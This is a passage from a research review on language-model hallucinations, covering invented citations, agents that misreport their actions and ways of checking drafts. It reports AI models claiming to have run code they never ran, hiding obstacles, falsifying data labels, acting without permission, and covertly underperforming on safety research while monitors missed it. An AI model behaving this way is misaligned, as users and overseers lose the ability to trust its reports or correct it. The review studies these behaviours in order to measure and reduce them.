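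Claude's lower rate may partly reflect its choice of sources. It cited encyclopedia pages much more often than GPT-5.2, which retrieved research papers more often. Encyclopedia pages are easy to open and make general statements, so claims based on them are easier to support. A researcher who needs the original paper would benefit less from Claude's advantage than the table suggests.

More reasoning gave mixed results. In law, without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude's stayed at 45% to 46% at all three of its settings. With more reasoning, both models cited more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong. Temperature again made almost no difference. Claude's average was 60.0% at zero and 59.6% at one.

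### Why wrong references come back

In law, research and medicine, hallucinations became more common over the three turns. A wrong reference in the first answer becomes input for the next two, as it would in an agent's transcript, and once a paper has appeared as a source, the model is likely to cite it again.

On research questions, models later repeated between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in their first answers. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning repeated 19 of 152.

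Fan and colleagues take these repeats as evidence that models build on their own mistakes. The repeats do suggest this, but a model could also invent the same reference twice independently. In the reruns by Spracklen and colleagues, the same invented package names often came back, although the runs shared no conversation. Asking the follow-up questions with the first answer removed would show how much the conversation contributes to the repeats.

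Exact repeats are also too rare to account for most of the later errors, at least for Claude. A wrong reference could still lead to more errors without being repeated. The simulated user writes each follow-up from the conversation so far, so it might ask for more detail about a finding that the model invented. The model would then face a question with a false premise, much like the clinical cases with made-up symptoms.

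The follow-up questions may also be harder. In programming, where hallucinations became less common over the three turns, conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to a single function or bug, which left less to invent. Narrower questions about a court case or a paper can lead to more invention, because fewer web pages mention the details needed to answer them.

### Obscure works and invented ones

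Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions to find out when models guess. Some were about things that do not exist, and others were about real things that few people have written about. The questions about art and research papers used the same templates for both kinds. The artworks included "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, a real work shown by a small gallery, and "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, which is invented. The obscure research papers were real and had fewer than 50 citations.

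The models tended to abstain on the invented items and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones, probably because an invented title matches nothing consistent in the training data, so no particular answer stands out. For an obscure work, the training data contains a few details, such as the artist's name or the subject of a paper. These details can make a specific answer probable even when it is wrong, and a guess about a real work has some chance of being right.

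The programming results fit this explanation. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 29% of its responses about Python and in 62% to 63% of those about Elixir and Scala, which have far fewer users.

But Dasu and colleagues found that models do not always recognize fictional JavaScript packages when asked to write a program. The package names combined familiar words. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more when asked for a single fact than when writing long answers. A model that abstains when asked about an unfamiliar painting may therefore still invent a source in a five-paragraph answer.

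GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning than without it, particularly on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's models abstained less with it.

### Newer models rarely invent references

All the models in HalluHard came out in 2025. Queen and Zou (2026) included later ones in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the findings came from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. Turner (2026), in a commentary on the study also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the leading models' rate of invented citations as at or near zero.

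This is a large improvement, but the score covers only whether the cited works exist. A literature review that cited only real papers but misdescribed half of them would get a perfect score. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2 with search had faulty references in 6.4% of its claims on research questions, but unsupported content in 51.6%.

Claude Opus 4.5's 38.6% rate of faulty references without search also can't be compared directly with a near-zero fabrication rate. HalluHard counts a real paper with a wrong detail as a faulty reference, and half of its research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The difference between the two studies' results must come partly from their different counting rules and questions, and partly from better models.

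Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" if, on the trend across models, no more than a fifth of the original effect remains. If the effect here is the share of fake citations, a rate of up to 11% would count as expired. Individual models can do much worse than the trend, and some still invent references. Invented package names and hallucinations in niche fields, two related problems, have only weakened. The persistence of hallucinations in niche fields is consistent with HalluHard's results on obscure subjects.

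Newer models have also improved on plain facts. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that rate for a Google model on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues. However, a low rate on short-answer questions does not show that a model represents its sources accurately.

### Fake references in journals and courts

Invented references became more common in scientific papers even as models improved. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. The number of references that matched no existing work rose sharply once language models came into wide use, reaching an estimated 146,932 in 2025. Yin calls this estimate conservative and found that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references.

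A separate audit of biomedical papers found far fewer, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. It identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references checked. The audit counted a reference as fabricated only if no database contained the title, and treated a real title with the wrong identifier as an ordinary error. The two studies also covered different papers, so the gap between their totals does not mean that either is wrong. Some of the fakes may come from deliberate misconduct or from paper mills, businesses that sell bogus research, rather than from a model.

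These counts are consistent with the finding that the newest models have almost stopped inventing references. Yin's estimate is for 2025, before many of those models existed, and authors still use older ones. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* cites Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, who attributes the rise since 2023 to wider use of language models, including older ones. If ten times as many authors use a model that invents references a fifth as often, the number of invented references doubles.

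Courts have seen a similar rise. According to Voss, a public tracker of US cases in which someone cited material invented by AI grew from about 200 entries in mid-2025 to 1,598 by June 2026. In one case, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the tracker's total can't be turned into an error rate. Part of the increase may also come from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more closely.

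HalluHard reports a rate for legal questions, but for general models with web search rather than products designed for legal research. Even with search, 33% of Claude Opus 4.5's legal claims and 36% of GPT-5.2's failed at least one of the two tests. A lawyer can catch a nonexistent case by looking up its name and number, but somebody has to read the judgment to find out whether the court in a real case decided what the filing claims.

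## Agents that report actions and observations that never happened

A user who reads "I ran the tests and they all pass" usually needs a log of the run to check whether the agent ran them. This is harder to check than a court case, which anyone can look up. Agents also act on false assumptions about what has happened so far. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in situations where this is likely, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted on something false 29% of the time and GPT-4o 34%. OpenAI's newer models make far fewer false reports than its older ones, but the GPT-6.2 models of November 2026 left obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra had.

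### Actions that conflict with the record

Zhang and colleagues sort an agent's hallucinations by what they conflict with:

- Instructions: the agent goes against the task, or acts on wishes that the user never stated.
- History: it repeats a step it has already completed, or ignores how an earlier step turned out.
- Observations: it clicks a button that is not on the page, or carries on as if a page had opened when it had not.

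Opening the wrong menu only because the agent doesn't know the software does not count.

These errors are hard to study because two runs of the same task soon diverge, so an error in one run may never appear in the next. Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments, including a simulated software company, and looked for steps where an agent was at risk of going wrong even though it had all the information it needed. They saved the complete text the model received at each of these steps. Any other model can then choose the next action from the same text.

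In one case, an agent at the simulated company has to tell several colleagues that their passwords are invalid and ask each for a new one. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click command is malformed and nothing happens. The snapshot contains the task, the history (including the attempted click) and a text description of the current page, which still shows the chat with Mike.

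A model that assumes the click worked will type Mark's message into the open chat with Mike and send him Mark's password. A faithful model will point out that the page has not changed and try again. In a full run, the error could spread if Mike replied with a new password and the agent recorded it as Mark's.

Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scores each response. It receives the tested model's written reasoning, its new and previous actions, and an explanation of the trap. A response scores 2 points if it recognizes the failed click and addresses it, and 0 if it continues as if the click had worked. Repeating the click without mentioning the failure counts as "incomplete" and scores 1 point, because the model may not have detected the failure. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that score 0.

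### Results by model

The table gives hallucination rates for six of the 13 models, all at temperature zero.

| Model | Question the agent cannot answer | Page did not change | Impossible goal | All snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 43% | 37% | 35% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 21% | 46% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 27% | 41% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41% | 46% | 41% | 32% |
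| GPT-4o | 32% | 39% | 59% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 56% | 65% | 43% |

(DeepSeek-reasoner's figures are incomplete because some snapshots were too long for it. The last column includes other settings, such as pop-up advertisements, which hardly any model fell for.)

People sometimes ask an agent questions it cannot answer. In a run published by the simulated company's developers, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a manager to approve taking some code repositories offline. When the manager asked how long this would last, the agent replied that it should take "about 1-2 weeks", although nothing in the task gave a duration.

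Most models did worst on impossible goals. In one task, GPT-4o had to sort a list by a nonexistent field called "Company eye" and selected the "Company" field instead. The agents could always report such a problem but rarely did. Assuming the benchmark's average scores count an incomplete action as half a faithful one, GPT-4o reported the problem in about 8% of these cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 13%. When they did not hallucinate, they mostly kept searching the page.

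On a sample of 160 actions, o4-mini agreed with human annotators only 76% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. A score of 0 also covers some failures that are not confident errors, such as waiting for a reply that has already arrived. Because the researchers chose steps where agents tend to fail, the rates apply only to those risky steps, which may be a small part of an ordinary run.

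The models date from 2024 and 2025. The *HalluWorld* results suggest that newer models may rarely misread the current page, as happened in the password case, but may still make mistakes about earlier steps. Those mistakes matter most when an agent reports on a long task.

### The program that o3 never ran

In April 2025, the non-profit research group Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which describes tests of an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code. In one conversation, it gave a user a large random prime number on request. When the user questioned the model, it reported that it had checked the number with a program, and it displayed the program's supposed output.

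The number was divisible by 3. The model then blamed a copying error and maintained that the program had found a real prime. It said it had lost that prime because it had already closed the session. In other conversations, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. Transluce was looking for this kind of behaviour, so its examples don't show how often ordinary users would have seen it.

Transluce suggested several causes. Some could affect any language model, such as a tendency to produce plausible details or to go along with a user who assumes that it can run code. Others come from the way developers train reasoning models. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model gains nothing by admitting that it could not do the work. Tests that reward guessing create the same problem. Imitating a code tool may also help on some training tasks, because writing out what a program would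 do can lead to the right answer. Training would then reinforce the imitation, which misleads users on other tasks.

Another cause was that OpenAI's software removed the model's reasoning from the transcript after each reply. When the user asked how the model had found the number, its input included the number but not the reasoning. The accurate answer would have been that it could no longer tell, but the model apparently assigned a higher probability to a typical account of how people find primes.

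Missing reasoning can explain why a model invents an account of earlier work, but not why it falsely claims to have done work in the same reply. Halstead and Westover describe such claims from o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. They asked it for the result of a program and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. When the model couldn't fulfill such requests, it sometimes claimed that it had. Its reasoning often showed what they interpret as deliberate deception. They suggest this could result from how OpenAI trained the model to reason about written rules, but also list other explanations.

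### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI has since tested for this behaviour before releasing new models. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared the model with o3 on questions about images that the researchers had removed. o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 9%. On coding tasks designed to elicit false reports, the rate of such reports fell from 47% with o3 to 17% with GPT-5. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

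OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a safety report published with the model, describes two similar tests. One uses coding tasks and counts misleading statements in the final message, including false claims that the model completed an action, had access to a tool, checked its work or was still working in the background. The other gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts final messages that don't mention that the tool was unavailable.

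With both models at their highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to mention the broken search tool ten times as often. Later that month, OpenAI ran slightly revised versions of the tests on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misleading statements was nearly eight times as high as GPT-6 Sol's, and its rate of failing to mention the broken tool was nearly 16 times as high.

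Part of the improvement may be due to the choice of comparison. According to OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5.6, the GPT-5.6 models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also criticized the GPT-6 Astra card for not always properly explaining how OpenAI ran its evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

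The two tests omit, by design, the standard instructions meant to discourage deception in OpenAI's products. Because the tests lack this prompt-level fix and use tasks chosen to invite dishonesty, the failure rates should be higher than in normal use.

For a more realistic measure, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final turn of each, with a language model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's attempts and 19.5% of Sol's. This category includes overstating confidence and exaggerating success, among other things, so only part of the 13.6% consists of false reports. The monitor may also have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, because it relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour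 than Sol's does. The possibility of a test also came up more often in Astra's reasoning (9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol), and a model may report more carefully when it treats a task as a test.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarizes reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the model did not always accurately disclose what it had and had not done, and it sometimes continued without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "laziness" on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

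Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reports that the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and found that this substantially reduced the omissions, which means some remained.

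An agent can leave out an obstacle without making a false statement. If it cannot find one of four sales files and writes "I analysed the three files available", its message is accurate, but if it writes "Here are the total sales for the year", a reader will assume that the total covers all four. The second message is a confident error even if every number in it comes from a real file.

A model told to report obstacles only needs to repeat the error message about the missing file, which is already in the transcript. Following the warning about invented medical details, by contrast, requires knowledge that the model may lack.

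OpenAI's tests compare only its own models, so they don't show how often current Claude or Gemini models make false reports. MIRAGE-Bench gave older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same snapshots. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed overall by at most five percentage points, too little to rank them reliably.

### Lost track, filled a gap or learned to report success

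An agent that writes "all tests pass" when one test failed may have lost track of the result, perhaps because the failure is many steps back in the transcript or because the software has removed it to save space. It may have filled a gap with what usually happens, since text about a bug fix often ends with passing tests. Or training may have taught it that reports of success score well, in which case it may make the claim even when the failure is clearly visible in the transcript.

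Loss of information cannot explain most of the MIRAGE-Bench errors, because Zhang and colleagues selected snapshots that contained enough evidence for a correct decision. In the password case, the evidence was in the latest observation. A model can still fail to use evidence in its input, but that is a different problem from losing the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues favour the gap-filling explanation. They think training on open-ended conversations encourages models to supply plausible details, which often helps in a chat but not when an agent needs to know whether a page has opened. In one snapshot, a model described the usual effect of a click instead of the page in front of it. It reasoned that after its click "we should now be in a chat window with Huang Jie", then wrote the message.

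Comparing the two DeepSeek models roughly tests whether training on outcomes causes these errors. DeepSeek-reasoner, which had much more of that training, hallucinated on 26% of snapshots, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-chat. Training on outcomes is therefore not necessary for these errors, and it may reduce some of them by improving the model's reasoning. But when a colleague asked something the agent couldn't know, the reasoning model hallucinated more often than the chat model, at 43% compared with 27%. Both sets of results are incomplete because of the length limit, so this reversal is only suggestive.

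Other evidence suggests that models misreport things they have the information to report correctly. The added Codex instructions reduced the omissions, which could not have happened if the models had lost all record of the obstacles. This doesn't show whether the omissions came from habit or from reward, however, because an instruction to mention problems would make models more likely to mention them in either case.

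Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task, and OpenAI reports the results in the system card. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. Explaining the harm should not affect forgetting, so at least some of the false labels probably had another cause. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction, much as o3 had defended its prime number. But the task concerned the welfare of AI models, so Astra may have had a reason to falsify data that it would not have in an ordinary coding task.

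A learned preference for reporting success also does not explain every case. On safety research tasks, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself, according to OpenAI researchers quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

Experiments could distinguish between the explanations by starting from a frozen run with one failed test and changing one thing at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

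| Change | If the model lost track | If it filled a gap | If it learned that success scores well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the failure message just before the final report | False reports largely disappear | False reports become rarer | Little change |
| Choose a task where tests usually fail | Little change | The model reports failures more often, including some that did not happen | The model still tends to report success |
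| State that a grader will rerun the tests | Little change | Little change | False reports become rarer |
| Compare versions from early and late in reward training | No particular trend | No particular trend | False reports increase where graders cannot check them |

The predictions are tendencies, since more than one cause may operate in the same run. Telling a model that a grader will rerun the tests could also prompt it to reread the transcript, which would reduce errors of every kind. Telling it that a grader will read only its final message would help to control for this. That message also mentions grading, but it should make false reports more common if the model has learned to please the grader.

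Researchers can also ask the model what happened in a setting where it has less reason to misreport. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this for factual claims by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, which helps distinguish lies from ignorance. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. To test an agent in a similar way, researchers could give the same model the full transcript in a new conversation and ask whether the tests passed. A correct answer would show that the model could read the record, and would be evidence against the explanation that it had lost track.

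OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for building such a question into training. The model learns to write a separate report on whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. If an agent claims success in its main answer and then discloses in the report that it skipped the tests, it had the information when it made the claim. If the report repeats the false claim, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have misread the record or may be repeating a lie.

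Anthropic compared ways of making models more honest, testing them on models that produce statements they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and further training against deception in general worked best. If a similar prompt stopped an agent's false reports, that would suggest the agent had been able to report accurately, though the prompt might instead have made it read the transcript more carefully.

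A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence of whether a false report was deliberate, as it did for o3-mini, but it often gives none. In most of the sessions where GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research, OpenAI's researchers found no obvious decision to underperform in its reasoning, and their monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. A false report is therefore not necessarily an honest mistake, even when the reasoning shows no sign of deception.

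## Checking by the same model, by a second model and by a tool

Developers often add a step that checks the draft, but it helps less when the checker tends to make the same errors as the writer. Suppose a model makes an error in 4% of the items it writes, and a checker misses 20% of errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss any error, 0.8% of items still contain one. Now suppose half of the errors come from false facts that the writer and checker have both learned, and the checker misses all of those and 20% of the rest. The shared errors leave 2% of items wrong and the others leave 0.4%, for a total of 2.4%.

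In the second case, the checker misses 60% of the writer's errors, but a developer who tested it on errors from another source might still find a miss rate of 20%. Adding a second checker of the same kind would reduce the rate of undetected errors from 0.8% to 0.16% in the first case, but only from 2.4% to 2.08% in the second.

### Chain-of-Verification

The cheapest checker to set up is the model that wrote the draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had one model carry out four steps:

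1. Draft an answer.
2. Write questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Rewrite the draft in light of the answers.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then writes a question about where each was born and answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. The final list keeps Trump and drops the other two.

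A model tends to repeat what is already in its prompt, so if the draft says Clinton was born in New York, the model can make the same mistake in step 3. The researchers therefore tested versions in which the model answered the questions without seeing the draft. The table shows results for Llama 65B, a 2023 Meta model, on requests to name people with a given profession and birthplace.

| | No check | Check with the draft visible | Check with the draft hidden |
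|---|---|---|---|
| Right names per answer | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Wrong names per answer | 2.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Share of names that were right | 17% | 29% | 36% |

Hiding the draft removed more than three-quarters of the wrong names, but also about a third of the right ones. Almost two-thirds of the remaining names were still wrong. The method did better on short biographies, where the share of supported facts rose from 56% to 71%. The number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3, so each still had about nine supported facts but only about half as many unsupported ones as before.

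The method works because a model can fail to use a fact in a long answer and still give it when asked directly. Only 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. Many of the errors the method removed were therefore semantic illusions. For very rare facts, a service that searched the web did better than this method.

Open questions ("Where was Hillary Clinton born?") also worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tended to answer yes regardless of the fact in the question.

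### Why models accept their own errors

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) measured how much the location of a mistake affects whether a model corrects it. Tsui illustrates the test with a user who asks for the sum of 1 and 1. In one version, the user adds that the answer is 3, and the model corrects the mistake. In the other, Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's own reply, and the model finishes the reply without correcting it.

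On average, 14 open models without reasoning training recovered from the planted mistake 64.5% less often when it was in the model's reply. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot. For Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, the gap was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the average gap by 89%, so the models were able to find most of these mistakes.

Tsui traces the gap to training examples. In the usual collections for chat models, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

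The 64.5% figure applies to planted mistakes, many of them trivial. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then corrected only 4% to 11% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. A developer who pastes a draft into a new conversation and asks for a review should therefore expect a modest gain.

A wrong answer from another source may also be easier for a model to reject because it is less plausible to that model. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model changed 75% of plausible wrong answers that GPT-4o had written, and 99% of answers that belonged to a different question. When asked to verify its own answers, it was strongly biased towards answering "yes".

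In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged answers in a fresh context with no sign of who had written them. They accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model was also more likely to accept its own errors than those of the other five. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each model was as a checker and how easily its own errors passed.

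Hiding the draft, as in Chain-of-Verification, did not help much here. When the models solved the problem again without seeing their wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. After five rounds of self-correction, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and the checker had accepted them. The models had corrected at most 6%.

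Reasoning models already check their work as they write, which leaves less for a separate self-check to find. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine tasks. They measured a checker's gain as the share of answers it accepts that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points.

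Self-checks produced the smallest gains, which were close to zero for the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Phrases such as "let me check" already appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a finished answer contained an error, the model had often missed it in one check already, so a second check was less likely to catch it.

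Asking a reasoning model the same question several times and taking the most common answer has a similar weakness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on, so agreement between samples is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

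Further training can improve self-checks. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models judged their own solutions to reasoning problems much more accurately after being trained to do so. The improvement may not extend to remembered facts such as dates, which, unlike those solutions, have no steps to inspect.

### How often different models make the same mistake

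Lu and colleagues found larger gains when the checker came from a different model family, though the gains shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. But even models from different companies share many errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different makers and designs.

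The 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not comparable to the half of the writer's errors that the checker shares in the example at the start of this section. Suppose the checker, answering on its own, would also get wrong 40% of the questions the writer gets wrong, and would give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It then shares 24% of the writer's errors. If it misses all of these and a fifth of the rest, about 1.6% of items remain wrong, twice the figure for independent errors.

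The same overlap distorts evaluations that use one model to grade another. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that model judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer too.

Voting among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority choice of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't identify which one.

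Models also invent the same software names, even without a list of options to choose from. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models in the study had invented. Zheng and colleagues found that 55% of invented Rust modules came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items, such as functions. A second model is therefore a weaker check on package names than on how to use a package.

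In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them, according to Song's logs. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

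In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65. These numbers are rough because Song used an automatic rule to match comments to planted errors and did not check the results by hand.

### What static analysis detects

A static analyser inspects code without running it. It compares the code with descriptions of the programming language and its libraries, so it can report that a library has no function of a given name even if every model has learned that name. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, published in April 2026, tested the existing Python analysers Mypy and Pyright, and a checker that the researchers built from library documentation. They ran all three on code that six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote for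 three sets of tasks.

The tools detected 16% to 70% of all errors and 14% to 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the tasks. The researchers then inspected a sample of about 200 hallucinations from each set. The table shows the results for Mypy and Pyright together.

| Task set | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
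| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column gives the researchers' estimate of the most errors this kind of tool could catch. Some of the remaining errors depend on data the tool has no access to, such as a table column that mixes numbers and text. Others come from unclear tasks in the test material. In ODEX and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the sampled failures arose because the task did not make clear what the code would receive or return. The limit could therefore be higher or lower in real projects.

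The analysers also miss errors that they could in principle detect, because they often lack detailed descriptions of the libraries. For example, one NumPy function requires a one-dimensional list, but the analysers' description of it does not mention the shape, so they accept a list of pairs. No analyser of this type can detect a false comment on working code.

The researchers also asked o3-mini whether each program would run. On the DS-1000 tasks, o3-mini found 73% of the errors in code by Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, while Pyright found 58%. In GPT-4's code, o3-mini found 43% and Pyright found 62%. A model may be adequate at checking code from a much weaker model but poor at checking code from a model closer to its own level.

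Even when a tool finds an error, the repair may make the code run without making it correct. After o3-mini rewrote GPT-4's faulty DS-1000 programs using Pyright's findings, the share of all programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave correct results rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%.

### Agents that do not look for counterexamples

Running code gives an agent facts that no static analyser has, but the agent must choose inputs that would expose a mistake. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, September 2026) tested agents on Python functions whose code they could not read. Each agent started with two examples of inputs and outputs, could try further inputs, and had to describe what the function did. The best model, Claude-4-Opus, described more than 45% of the 741 functions poorly.

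The researchers had a language model sort the failures of the three strongest models. In 48.7% of them, the agent had explored too little, trying ordinary inputs and rarely any that might refute its hypothesis. In another 43.3%, the agent settled on a description that contradicted an example it had already seen, which the researchers call overconfidence. For example, one function returned "true" only if a capital letter followed a lower-case one. Claude-4-Opus saw it return "false" for "ABC", yet concluded that it returned "true" for any text with a capital letter.

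Invented examples caused only 0.7% of these failures. The agents got accurate results from the function but drew wrong conclusions from them. Most of the models tested did no better with access to the function than with only the two starting examples.

The researchers added instructions drawn from software testing, such as trying boundary values and searching for counterexamples, but performance did not improve. Training small models with rewards for choosing inputs that tested the current hypothesis helped somewhat. The models explored more, and their average score rose by 0.13 on a five-point scale.

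A coding agent that writes its own tests can fail in the same way. If it misunderstands what a function should do, it may test only inputs for which its incorrect code gives the expected result. It could then truthfully report that all tests pass, but concluding that the function works would be a confident error.

### Access to facts the writer lacked

Some answers are easier to check than to produce. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid requires only the rules. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on logic and mathematics than on questions about specialized facts, where the checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the writer. For example, a model that never learned when a lighthouse opened can't verify the date with more reasoning.

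In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that if all of a program's reviewers work from the same written requirements and the same assumptions about the environment, more reviews add scrutiny but no new evidence that those assumptions are true. A call to a nonexistent function would fail immediately in the real environment, even if every reviewer had approved it.

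The next table applies this to several errors already discussed. The entries are expectations based on the separate studies, since no single experiment has compared all these checks.

| Error | Same model | Second model | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date that the writer can recall when asked directly | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it | Search, if a source gives the date |
| Wrong date that the writer never learned correctly | Unlikely to catch it | Can catch it if it has learned the date | Search, if a source gives the date |
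| Invented package | May reject the name when asked about it alone | Can catch it unless it has learned the same wrong name | Registry lookup, unless somebody has registered the name |
| Invented setting for a real function | May catch it | May catch it | Static analysis, if the library description lists the settings |
| False claim that the tests passed | Can catch it if the log is in the prompt | Can catch it if the log is in the prompt | Running the tests again |

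A second model given the log of a run may be more useful than a stronger model given only the final report. The log contains the fact that would expose a false claim, and the stronger model cannot supply that fact from general knowledge.

### False alarms, time and money

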